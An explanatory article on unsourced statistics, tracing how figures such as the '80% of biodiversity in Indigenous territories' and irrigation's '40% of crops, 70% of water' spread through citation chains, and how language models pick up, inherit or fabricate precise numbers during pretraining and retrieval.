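# How language models learn and repeat precise statistics that have no source

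## What an unsourced statistic is and how a language model comes to state a number

An unsourced statistic is a specific figure that people state as fact even though nobody can find data or a method behind it. A well-known example is the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity is in Indigenous territories. Others concern crime, poverty or the habits of companies, and some have circulated for decades in newspapers, official reports and speeches. Critics have called them "mythical numbers" since the 1970s and, more recently, "zombie statistics".

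Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write from large collections of text, much of it from the web. Those collections contain unsourced statistics alongside sound ones, and a model may repeat either kind when a user asks for a number. It may also write a figure that nobody has published. If the chatbot can search the web, it may copy a number from a page it finds. In all these cases, the reader sees a precise number stated confidently.

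### What counts as unsourced

According to the Population Reference Bureau (PRB), a demographic research organisation, no solid research supports the claims that women own less than 2% of the world's land, make up 70% of the world's poor, and provide between 60% and 80% of agricultural labour in Africa. PRB says people have repeated these figures until they came to be treated as official fact.

A statistic is unsourced if it has no primary source, meaning a document that produced it by measurement, survey or calculation, even when we know who first circulated it. In the early 1950s the Kefauver Committee, a US Senate inquiry into organised crime, published an estimate that gambling in the United States took in $20 billion a year. A member of its staff admitted that they "had no real idea of the money spent". A Californian commission had suggested $12 billion and a man in Chicago $30 billion,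 so the staff chose $20 billion as a balance between the two. The policy analyst Max Singer recounted this in a 1971 article on crime figures, which Tufte (2006) reprinted in *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers*. The figure's history is unusually complete, and it includes no measurement of gambling. Choosing a number between two guesses is a kind of calculation, but this one was not based on any data.

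An unsourced statistic can still be accurate. Gamblers may have lost about $20 billion, but nobody can tell from the figure itself whether it is close, or whether it is too high or too low.

Three other things look much like an unsourced statistic. One is a false figure that has a real source. Around 1970, officials and research groups commonly put the value of property that heroin addicts stole in New York City at $2 billion to $5 billion a year. This figure came with a method, which Singer set out. The city had 100,000 addicts, each with a habit costing $30 a day, so together they needed about $1.1 billion a year. Dealers in stolen goods pay a quarter of an item's value or less, so the addicts had to steal $4 billion to $5 billion worth. Singer then came at the total from the other side:

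- Shops in the city sold about $15 billion of goods a year, and if shoplifters took 1% of that, they took $150 million.
- Half a million burglaries at $200 each came to $100 million.
- Street robberies, at 800,000 a year and $100 each, added a smaller sum.

Even if addicts committed every one of these thefts, the total was only some $300 million, and Singer concluded that the accepted figure was about ten times too high. He could show this because the working was there to test. (So can anyone who tests his own: the reprinted text puts the robberies at $8 million, but 800,000 times $100 is $80 million.)

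The example also shows that the boundary is not clear. The calculation started from a figure of 100,000 addicts, which was itself a popular, informal estimate. If any input to a calculation is unsourced, the result is poorly supported even when the method is visible.

A true figure quoted without its source differs from an unsourced statistic, which has no source to find. Singer wrote that New York had something like two and a half million households and cited nothing for it. The omission is a fault in the article, but a reader who doubts the number can look it up because census-takers count households. The two kinds of figure look identical on the page, and readers can tell them apart only by searching for a source. A failed search doesn't prove that there is none, since a forgotten survey may turn up later.

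An estimate that its author labels as an estimate is not an unsourced statistic either. Singer's best guess for addict theft was a quarter of a billion dollars. He described his inputs as neither "sacred or substantiated" and invited readers to substitute their own. He said he would be very surprised if he were wrong by a factor of ten, and that an error by a factor of two would not affect his argument. A later writer could turn his estimate into an unsourced statistic by repeating only the number.

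In *Continued Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, a follow-up to Singer's article, Peter Reuter argued that government agencies routinely produce such figures because the public expects government to know much more than it does. He added that few people criticize the numbers because the parties with an interest in them all want them high, and because the numbers hardly affect policy.

### The woozle effect and circular reporting

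The woozle effect occurs when a claim gains credibility from citations of a source that does not adequately support it. The name comes from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, in which Pooh and Piglet walk around a clump of trees, following their own multiplying tracks in the belief that a woozle made them. Beverly Houghton coined the term at a criminology meeting in 1979. In 1980 Richard Gelles, who studied family violence, illustrated it by showing how other writers had presented findings from his small sample as if they applied to a large one.

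Circular reporting is a related failure, in which information seems to come from several independent sources but comes from only one. In 2008 a student added an invented nickname, "Brazilian aardvark", to the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. Several British newspapers then used the name, as did books from two university presses. Sometimes a journalist repeats an unsourced line from Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor later cites the journalist's article to support that line.

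A reader can expose a woozle by opening the cited document and finding that it does not support the claim. Circular reporting is harder to catch this way, because every document in the circle may state the claim plainly. The mistake is to count those documents as independent sources. This matters for language models because they learn from text in bulk, and a thousand pages that repeat a figure all add to the training text, whether or not any of the pages' writers checked it.

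### How a model produces a number

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Software first splits the text into tokens, so "62% of companies" might become "62", "%", "of" and "companies". The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Because a sentence usually has several plausible continuations, the choice is partly random, and, as OpenAI explains in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the same question may produce different answers.

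A language model produces digits the same way it produces any other text. Unless the surrounding software supplies a calculator or a database, the model doesn't count companies or look up figures in a table. A percentage appears in the answer because its tokens were probable at that point in the sentence.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers fix most of their values in pretraining, the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the task is always to predict the next token. Write a document as the tokens x₁ to xₙ and all the parameters together as θ. Training then adjusts θ to make this sum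 as large as possible across all documents:

log P(x₁; θ) + log P(x₂ | x₁; θ) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ)

Each term measures how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a web page contains the words "a survey found that 62% of companies", and the model, after processing the words up to "that", gives "62" a probability of one in fifty. Training then shifts the parameters very slightly to make "62" more probable in that position. The calculation is the same whether a statistician counted the companies or a copywriter made the number up.

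Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue text but does not yet reliably give useful answers to questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on selected data, such as examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones, often using the judgements of human raters. Post-training has a large influence on whether the model replies with a bare percentage, adds a hedge, or responds that no reliable figure exists.

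The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include filters, a chat interface and web access. Web access makes retrieval possible, meaning the system can fetch documents, often through a search engine, and put their text in the model's input with the user's question. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters. The fetched text affects the probabilities only while it remains in the input, so a page can influence an answer without having been in the training data.

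### Why training keeps no record of the source

*Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (Gao, Huang et al., 2026) proposes recording a unit of knowledge as κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ), where c is the content and f is the form in which it is stored. C holds the conditions under which the content is supposed to be true, such as a population and a period. The provenance, π, covers where the content came from and what supports it, and ρ is its status, such as whether it was observed or inferred. For a survey result, C might be "firms with more than fifty staff, Belgium, 2019" and π the survey report. An unsourced statistic has content but no provenance, and often no conditions.

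Ordinary pretraining does not build records of this sort, even from documents that supply all the parts. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes models as "often oblivious" to the sources of what they have learned, and attributes this to standard practice. A document enters training only as a sequence of tokens, with no identifier that the model must learn to associate with the contents, and the training objective does not reward remembering where a sentence came from. Developers also commonly pack several documents into one training sequence, with only a marker between them. Khalifa and colleagues explore inserting an identifier into each document and training the model to produce it along with the answer.

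The way parameters store information adds to the difficulty. Every document adjusts the same set of numbers, so there is no separate entry for each text that a label could be tied to. OpenAI says its models do not retain copies of their training data, but acknowledges in its *Technology and data explainer* that they may occasionally repeat widely quoted content. Both can be true because, if a sentence occurs often enough in the training text, the parameters can come to make each of its tokens highly probable after those before it. The model will then reproduce the sentence without having a stored copy.

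If many pages name a source in their text, as in "according to a 2019 survey, 62% of companies", the model may learn the attribution together with the number. But it learns both as wording, and could attach "according to a 2019 survey" to a different percentage just as fluently. Gao and colleagues write more generally that once knowledge is in the parameters, it is no longer attached to its provenance and conditions, so nobody can cite, audit or cleanly retract it.

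### Three routes to the same sentence

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how common it is for companies to test their backups every year, and the chatbot replies, "62% of companies test their backups every year." This could have happened in three ways.

A model may state a number because the sentence, or something close to it, was in its training text. Researchers call what a model can recall in this way parametric memory. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it by whether a model can retrieve facts using only the information in its parameters. Models routinely recall sound statistics this way too. A false or unsourced number recalled this way is an inherited figure, which the model states because people had already written it.

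The training text may instead have contained no figure for backup tests, but it will still have contained many sentences of the form "N% of companies do X". From these the model has learned that N is usually under 100 and quite often between 50 and 90. Once an answer has begun "The share of companies that test their backups every year is", the sentence needs a number next, and the model spreads its probability over the plausible ones. The software then picks one, perhaps 62, though it might pick 70 another time. Such a number is a fabricated figure, meaning one that a model generates although no text it was trained on or retrieved gives that number for that claim.

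On the remaining route, the chatbot ran a web search and the model copied the sentence from a page in the results. Any fault is then in the page. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) gives an example that doesn't involve a statistic. In February 2025, Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

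The word "hallucination" does not separate these cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it for plausible falsehoods, and mentions another common definition, output that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. A false figure that a model memorised from the web is a hallucination only under the first definition, and a made-up figure that happens to be correct is one only under the second. "Inherited" and "fabricated" avoid this confusion because they refer to where the number came from.

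In practice the routes can be hard to tell apart, because a model may have memorised a figure that also appears on a page in its input. Gao and colleagues point out that placing a document in the model's input and citing it does not show that the answer depended on it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) explains that a supporting passage adds little to a claim the model is already confident about, and that once the passage is in the prompt, a memorised claim looks the same as one taken from the passage. Retrieval does not rule out fabrication either, since a model given a page about backups with no percentage on it can still supply one.

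The distinction is still worth making because the remedies differ. For inherited figures, developers can correct or filter the training text, but only before they train; deleting the web page afterwards leaves the parameters of existing models unchanged. Cleaner text will not stop fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argue that the pretraining objective would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. Abstention, where the model declines to give an answer it has no basis for, would help here. Developers can address figures from retrieved pages by changing how the system chooses pages and whether it checks them. A correction to a page can take effect the next time the system fetches it, but will not change answers that users have already received.

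Calibration matters for abstention, which depends on some measure of when a model is likely to be wrong. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) defines calibration as how well the probabilities that a model assigns match actual frequencies. If a model attaches 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims and about eighty of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. This confidence is separate from any percentage inside the claim, so in "I am 80% sure that 62% of companies test their backups", calibration concerns the 80%.

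Calibration is hard to check for unsourced statistics because somebody has to mark each claim right or wrong, and there may be no established value to mark it against. The probability of a token is also a poor substitute for confidence in a fact. It reflects how text of that kind tends to continue, so a figure repeated on thousands of pages can receive a very high probability even if no data supports it.

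## How unsourced figures spread through citations

Writers usually take a statistic from another document, and citing that document makes the number look supported. If that document also took the number from elsewhere, a reader who wants to know whether anyone measured it has to follow a citation chain, in which each document cites the next for the same claim. Two groups of researchers have done this for well-known environmental figures. One group traced the claim that 80% of the world's biodiversity is in Indigenous territories and found no data behind it. The other traced the claim that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and takes 70% of its fresh water, and found that some data exist but most of the references don't lead to them.

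### The 80% biodiversity figure

In *A baseless statistic could harm the Indigenous Peoples*, Fernández-Llamazares, Fa and colleagues (2024) investigated where the 80% claim came from and who had used it. They searched Google Scholar and the Web of Science for literature published up to 1 August 2024, using combinations of "Indigenous", "80%" and "biodiversity" and variants such as "eighty", "percent" and "biological diversity".

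Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues found no use of the claim before 2002. That year a report for the UN Commission on Sustainable Development credited Indigenous Peoples with nurturing 80% of the world's biodiversity on their ancestral lands, but gave no source. Four more reports made similar unsourced statements over the next six years. In 2008 the World Bank repeated the figure in a report on Indigenous Peoples and conservation. Judging by later citations, the researchers think this report did the most to spread the claim through academic writing.

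The World Bank report does name a source, a 2005 publication by the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington. That publication contains no estimate for the world. The closest it comes is a remark that seven Indigenous communities in the Philippines had kept more than 80% of their original, species-rich forest. The number matches and the subject is similar, but the sentence is about how much forest was still standing in seven places. A document cited for a claim that it does not contain is a dead end. (It is at least a real document, unlike some of the references that language models produce.)

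Three other documents cite a chapter in the 2001 *Encyclopedia of Biodiversity*. One of them, a 2009 report by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), states that Indigenous territories contain about 80% of the world's remaining biodiversity. In the encyclopedia, however, the number refers to ecoregions, which are large areas with distinctive species and habitats. The analysis behind the chapter divided the world's land into 136 ecoregions and found that one or more Indigenous peoples lived in nearly 80% of them. An ecoregion counts in full even if Indigenous territory covers only a single valley, and the count doesn't measure how many of its species live inside that territory.

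Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues call the encyclopedia chapter the earliest *potential* source. Its date and number fit, but the 2002 report cites no source, so nobody has shown that its writers had read the chapter.

Gigafact, an online fact-checking service, soon dropped this caution and presented the critique's hedged finding as definite. It had confirmed the 80% claim in 2020. On 17 September 2024, thirteen days after the critique appeared in *Nature*, it retracted that verdict and published a rewritten version of *Is 80% of the world's biodiversity found in Indigenous lands?* (2020). In the new text, Gigafact states that the critique "found the number's origin to be a 2001 analysis", and that later publications such as the World Bank report misreported it. The World Bank report doesn't cite that analysis.

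By August 2024 the figure was in at least 348 documents. Of these, 186 were peer-reviewed journal articles, and well-known journals such as *The Lancet Planetary Health* and *BioScience* published some of them. Another 19 were news articles for specialist readers, including one in *Nature*. The conservation group WWF repeated the claim, and so did James Cameron while promoting his *Avatar* films in 2022. An article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* raised the share to about 85%. The search found only two documents that questioned the figure: a blog post and a footnote in a policy brief. A person reading this literature, or a language model trained on it, would have been exposed to more than 170 documents repeating the claim for each one that questioned it.

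### Objections to the critique

The critique calls the 80% figure "wrong", but failing to find a source shows only that the figure is unsupported. The true value could still be close to 80%. Calling the figure wrong depends on a separate argument, that nobody could have measured it.

Calculating the percentage of biodiversity in an area requires a unit to count and data on where those units are. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, defines biodiversity as diversity within species, between species and of ecosystems, and no common unit covers all of that. People usually count species instead, but scientists have yet to describe millions of species, know little about where most of them live, and have especially patchy records for Indigenous lands. By this argument, any other percentage, such as 60% or 90%, would be just as wrong.

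Shankland (2024), in *Why we need to watch our language around Indigenous territories and biodiversity*, accepts that the figure has no evidence base. He objects to the headline in *Nature* that there was "no basis" for the claim. He argues that people who see only the headline will conclude that Indigenous territories don't matter much for biodiversity, and that opponents of Indigenous land rights will make use of it. He would have preferred a call to replace the evidence-free statistic with evidence-based ones.

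The article offers replacements for the 80% figure. Indigenous Peoples manage or hold tenure rights over more than a quarter of the world's land, according to a 2018 analysis, and that land overlaps with at least 37% of the world's remaining natural land. It also includes more than a third of the world's intact forest landscapes. About 60% of land mammal species with reliable habitat data have more than a tenth of their range there. These figures are harder to remember than 80%, and each describes something different. Shankland expects good "killer statistics" to be hard to develop.

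Proven Sustainable's *Far From “Baseless”*, a newsletter essay, defends the number itself. Its most specific argument is that an estimated one million species live in Yasuní, a forest region in Ecuador, and scientists have identified about 1.5 million species worldwide, so one Indigenous community may be protecting nearly two-thirds of the total. The two numbers are not comparable, because the estimate for Yasuní must include a great many species that nobody has described, while the 1.5 million covers only identified species.

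The essay also suggests that the 186 journal articles probably contained good research alongside the 80% figure. That may be true, but that research would support only what it measured. The essay gives no source for the number. It accepts that an accurate figure would be nearly impossible to determine and proposes treating 80% as a "rallying point".

Both critics worry about harm to Indigenous Peoples. This part of the dispute is harder to settle because the harm depends on how the public and policymakers react. Fernández-Llamazares and colleagues, three of whom identify as Indigenous, expect more damage from continued use, since opponents could discredit anyone who repeats the figure. Some Indigenous leaders had told them they already avoid endorsing it. Forest Peoples Programme, an Indigenous-rights organisation whose staff had helped write the critique, publicised it in *The central roles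 played by indigenous peoples in biodiversity conservation* (2024).

Garnett and Fernández-Llamazares (2024) add in *For decades, we've been told 80% of the world's biodiversity is found* that nobody gives a percentage of biodiversity for protected areas, because readers would find it implausible. They argue that accepting a lower standard for Indigenous lands could be patronising, and that scientists who knowingly leave an inconvenient error uncorrected support disinformation by default. Neither side offers evidence about what readers of the critique believed afterwards.

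### Treating a belief as a network

Researchers can trace a figure back from a few influential reports when the chain of citations is short. For a larger literature, they use a method from *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009). Greenberg, a neurologist, developed it to study a medical belief that didn't involve a number. Many papers stated that beta amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis.

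He collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief and extracted each statement about it with its supporting references. He then drew a network in which the papers were nodes and the 675 citations between them were links. A citation path is any route along the links. If paper A cites B, and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A through B to C. The number of paths grows quickly as these chains lengthen. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553.

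Very little of this growth came from new experiments. Ten papers contained the relevant primary data. The four that supported the belief, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the citations to primary data, and the six that weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%. About 95% of all paths ran through four review articles by a single research group, which contained no original data. Greenberg used the term "amplification" for this kind of growth, in which citations for a claim increase without any new evidence.

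He also found claims that became firmer as authors cited them. One paper suggested that certain amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage to the muscle. Greenberg called this conversion of a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone "transmutation". Of 37 citations for the idea that amyloid builds up early, nine were dead ends, leading to papers with no statement about timing.

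Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the belief was true, and his citation network could not have settled that. The network shows what a community's confidence in the belief depends on. Building it requires judgement, because someone has to read each sentence and decide what it claims, and readers may reasonably differ. This is easier with numbers, since anyone can check whether a document contains "70%".

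### Irrigation's 40% and 70%

Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied the method to two numbers that writers on water and farming often use together. These writers say that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and accounts for 70% of its freshwater withdrawals. Writers have made one or both claims in more than 3,000 documents over the past fifty years, generally in the opening lines, to show that the subject matters. The 70% figure is also an input to a widely used computer model of the land surface, and the World Bank cites it when arguing that countries will have to move water from farms to cities and industry.

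Puy and colleagues built the network by searching the Dimensions database for documents whose full text contained words such as "irrigation", "water", "global" and "70" within 25 words of one another. They then checked whether each document made the claim. If it did, they recorded the sentence and any source it cited, added that source to the collection, and examined it the same way.

The researchers built a graph with documents as nodes and supporting citations as arrows. They labelled each document by whether it produced data for the figure, cited another document for it, stated it with neither data nor a citation, or did not contain it. A reader who follows a reference to a document in the last group cannot trace the figure any further.

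| | Food: 40% of crops | Water: 70% of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the network | 764 | 2,926 |
| Citations between them | 660 | 2,803 |
| Paths that end in a dead end | about 40% | about 30% |
| Paths that end in a document with the figure but no data or citation | about 40% | about 30% |
| Range that available data allow | 18–50% | 45–90% |

About 80% of the paths for the food figure and 60% of those for the water figure therefore reach no data. The true shares may be higher, because another 11% of paths end in documents that the researchers could not obtain. However, the study's formula divides the number of documents that lead to such an endpoint by the number of documents in the network, so the percentages may be closer to shares of documents than shares of paths. A document that cites several sources could also fall into both categories, and adding them would then count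 it twice. These issues might affect the exact percentages, but they don't affect the broad result.

Roughly 30% of the documents in each network are endpoints, where the chain of citations stops. Only about 1.5% of these endpoints provide supporting data (three or four documents for food and about thirteen for water), though a reader might take them all for hundreds of independent confirmations.

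The oldest primary sources in the networks are also narrower than the claims. For food, the earliest is a 1974 book in Russian by the Soviet hydrologist L'vovich. He projected that irrigation would need to supply 40% of the world's grain in 2000, a figure that excludes all other crops. For water, the earliest is a 1992 report by the World Resources Institute that drew on national statistics from France, the United States and the Soviet Union. Each was cited only once in the networks, so they probably did little to spread the numbers.

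The most cited source is Aquastat, FAO's database on water and agriculture. Aquastat and its sister database, Faostat, are the only two of the ten most cited documents that hold relevant data. The other eight cite another source, state the figure without support, or don't contain it.

A single document can greatly amplify an unsourced figure. One article supports the 70% figure with 23 references. Eight of them are dead ends, and none of the 39 citation paths that start from the article reaches a primary source. In the food network, at least six documents cite the UN's 2014 *World Water Development Report* for the 40% figure, which is not in the report. Readers would have little reason to suspect either problem, because a long list of references usually suggests careful work.

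Transmutation affects about 9% of paths. One document states that irrigated agriculture accounts for 40% of global food production and cites a source that gives 40–45%. Other writers dropped an "approximately" or an "up to", and a few turned an upper limit into a lower limit. In about 8% of paths, the citing document adds a hedge that the cited document lacks, so citation does not always make claims firmer.

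Sometimes the number stays the same while its meaning changes. Some authors write that irrigation *consumes* 70% of fresh water, but cite a source that gives the figure for withdrawals. Farmers withdraw water from rivers and aquifers, but they consume only the part that does not flow back. The changed claim therefore implies that far less water is left for everyone else than the original does.

#### What the data allow

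Puy and colleagues then checked whether the two numbers might be right anyway. Aquastat provides weak support for the food figure, because its series on irrigated grain covers 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and consists almost entirely of values carried forward unchanged since 1995. For water, the average share across countries is close to 70% only if the largest water users are weighted more heavily.

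So the researchers rebuilt both calculations from all the datasets and models they could find. For food they used wheat and maize as stand-ins, and the formula is simple:

irrigated share = (Yᵢ × Aᵢ) / (Yᵢ × Aᵢ + Yᵣ × Aᵣ)

Suppose farmers irrigate 300 million hectares and get 4.5 tonnes of wheat per hectare, against 3.5 tonnes on rain-fed land. Irrigated land then produces about 36% of the total if the world has 700 million hectares of rain-fed cropland, but about 19% if it has 1,600 million. Published estimates of the rain-fed area differ by that much, and this input accounts for nearly 80% of the uncertainty in the result.

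The researchers ran the calculation many times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. The irrigated share of grain came out between 18% and 50%, and was below 40% in four runs out of five. Irrigation's share of water withdrawals ranged from 45% to 90%, with the great majority of runs between 70% and 85%. Both familiar figures are therefore possible, but 40% is probably too high and 70% is, if anything, too low. The ranges are likely to be too narrow, partly because most of the water models rely on the same map of irrigated land. At least four other maps exist, and they disagree with it, in places by a factor of a hundred.

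Data exist for the irrigation figures, unlike the 80% figure, so they are not strictly unsourced, even though most people who repeat them cite references that don't lead to the data. They also show that a number can spread through bad citations and still fall within the plausible range. A broken chain of citations is a reason to withhold confidence in a figure, but only a fresh calculation can show whether it is too high or too low.

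### How often citers copy a reference

A citation network shows where references lead, but not why so many writers cite documents that lack the claim. One likely explanation is that they copied the reference from another paper's list without opening the document.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* (Treasure, 2014) describes a citation network of 51 studies of lung surgery for bowel cancer that has spread. Fourteen of the 51 cite a 1944 lecture on progress in chest surgery. The lecture's title does not suggest any connection to the operation, and a literature search would not have found it, so Treasure concludes that authors must have passed the reference from one to another. The only comparative study, which questioned whether the operation helps, received two citations.

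In *Theory of citing*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011) used misprints to estimate how often people copy references from other papers. The same misprint in several papers suggests copying, because a person who mistypes the page number from the original paper will usually make a new mistake. By late 2002, a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had received 4,301 citations. Of these, 196 contained a misprint in the volume, page or year, but there were only 45 distinct misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

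So 151 of the 196 citers had apparently repeated somebody else's error. Simkin and Roychowdhury gave the other 45 the benefit of the doubt and assumed that they had consulted the original. With D distinct misprints among T misprinted citations, the share R of citers who consulted the original is

R ≈ D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23

Some of the 45 may have made a new mistake while copying, so the pair also built a model. Each new citer comes across the reference in a paper that already cites the original. With probability R the citer consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the citer introduces a new misprint with probability M. A citation is therefore faulty if the citer makes a new error, or makes none but copies from a citation that was already faulty. Once the faulty share of all N citations has settled at a steady level, it must satisfy

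T/N = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

Solving for T/N gives

T/N = M / (R + M − RM)

If citers introduce a new misprint 1% of the time and all of them consult the original, R is 1 and the formula gives an error share of 1%. If only 20% consult it, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.01 − 0.002 = 0.208, and the share rises to about 4.8%.

| Citers who consult the original (R) | Citations with an error (T/N), if M = 1% |
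|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 9.2% |

People are equally careless in every row, but the error share rises as fewer of them go back to the original, which is the only step in the model that removes an existing mistake. The physics paper is close to the 20% row, since its 45 distinct misprints are about 1% of the citations and all 196 misprints are 4.6%. Across the twelve papers that Simkin and Roychowdhury studied, the model's estimates of R ranged from 11% to 58%. A pooled analysis gave a best estimate of 18%.

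Copying a reference does not prove that the citer never read the paper. Someone might read it closely and then paste the reference from a colleague's list to save typing. Simkin and Roychowdhury argue in *Read before you cite!* that this must be rare, because a person with the paper at hand has little reason to copy the reference from elsewhere, and anyone who used a faulty reference to look for the paper would probably notice the mistake. They concede in *Theory of citing* that they cannot rigorously prove this. It is therefore safer to read R as the share of citers who took the reference from the original or another trusted source. The share who read the paper could be much higher.

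Other objections matter less. Authors sometimes repeat their own misprint in several papers, and allowing for this raises the simple estimate for the physics paper from 23% to 29%. Some misprints are also easier to make than others, so two people might make the same one independently. But even if one misprint in fifty took a particular form by chance, that form would have appeared about four times among the 196 misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

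A misprinted page number is only a proxy for an error of content. A reader with some knowledge of the subject might doubt a false statistic, but nobody can tell that a page number is wrong by looking at it. However, a striking figure gives people a reason to repeat it, which a page number does not.

Simkin and Roychowdhury mention one small study of errors in quoted text. Two sociologists had introduced three distortions into a passage they quoted from a book. Seven later papers cited them and used the passage, and six of those papers repeated all three distortions. Unlike a misprint, an unsourced statistic has no correct original to return to, so a citer who checks can only find that the data are missing and leave the number out.

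### How often a cited source fails to support the claim

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) measures quotation errors, in which the cited source does not support what the author wrote. It distinguishes these from citation errors, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page. The review combines 46 studies in which researchers compared about 32,000 statements in medical publications with their cited sources.

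They found that 16.9% of the statements misrepresented their source. In 8.0% the error was serious, usually meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. In one example, authors made firm statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned it. Minor errors often involved numbers, as when a paper reported "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review for a finding that the review took from another source. Error rates have not improved since researchers began measuring them in the 1980s.

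Error rates vary widely around these averages, and the reviewers calculate that a new study could plausibly find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%. They had to estimate how many statements had been checked in 22 of the studies, and those studies gave lower rates than the rest. They think their figures are more likely too low than too high. The review covers claims of every kind, but only in medicine, and it leaves out the web, where checking is presumably no better.

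The serious error rate of 8% is far below the 30% to 40% of irrigation paths that reach dead ends, but the rates are not directly comparable. Baethge and Jergas count single steps from a statement to its source, while Puy and colleagues count whole paths, so one widely cited dead end can account for many failed paths. They also chose figures that authors mention in passing and may treat with less care than claims central to their argument.

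Small error rates add up over a chain of citations. If each citation had an 8% chance of a serious error, independently of the others, about a third of chains with five citations would contain at least one. Real citations are not independent, because writers copy references from each other. When they copy a bad reference, many chains contain the same error, and readers can learn little about how many people checked a figure by counting the documents that agree on it.

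## How models learn a figure from repeated text

A careful reader can discount documents that copied a figure from one another, but pretraining has no step that does this. When papers repeat a figure by copying it, a model can therefore learn to recall it more strongly.

### What one exposure does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this process in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*. They used OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions and training data, and resumed pretraining from versions trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, which could not have appeared in the model's earlier training data, into the ordinary training text. After each training step, they measured the log probability the model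 assigned to key phrases in test sentences. Some sentences repeated the passage word for word, some paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine several of its statements.

Each time the passage came up in training, the log probability jumped shortly afterward, then fell as training moved on to other text. If the passage came up again before the gain had disappeared, the next jump started from a higher level. On this account, a model learns a fact when small gains build up faster than they fade.

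The fading slows down with time. A model loses about as much of its gain between the 10th and 100th step after the last exposure as between the 100th and the 1,000th. This makes the spacing of exposures important as well as their number. As a simplified illustration, suppose each exposure adds g to the log probability of a number, and a fraction r of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. (The measured fading is not a fixed fraction, but this keeps the sum easy.) After many exposures the gain levels off at

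g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

Let g be 0.5. If the figure comes up often enough for 90% of the gain to survive each interval, the total levels off at 5. That multiplies the probability by e⁵, or about 148, so a probability that started at 0.1% ends up near 15%. If the figure is rarer and only half the gain survives, the total levels off at 1 and the probability stays below 0.3%, however long training continues. Chang and colleagues propose a limit of this kind, the learnability threshold. A fact that recurs at longer intervals than the threshold never becomes probable enough to appear in answers. They estimated the threshold by extending fitted lines beyond the data, and they expect it to vary between facts.

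The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model, but checkpoints from late in pretraining gained no more per exposure than early ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that large corpora help mainly because they bring more facts above the threshold.

They also compared ten identical copies of a passage with ten paraphrases. The copies produced bigger jumps in probability, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end of the measurements the total gains were similar. With paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on the original wording. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) likewise reports that models learn better when training also presents the same knowledge in other ways.

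Developers routinely remove duplicate text from their corpora, which should make a model less likely to learn an unsourced statistic that spreads by copy and paste. But an author who takes a number from another document usually writes a new sentence around it, and deduplication leaves those sentences in place. A long citation chain may therefore supply the varied wording that helps a model give the figure in answer to a question that wasn't in its training data.

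### How many exposures it takes

Researchers had already found that trained models recall a fact better when it appears more often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues took trivia questions and counted the documents in each model's training corpus that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of the questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

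People, unlike the models, did best on questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To test the cause directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

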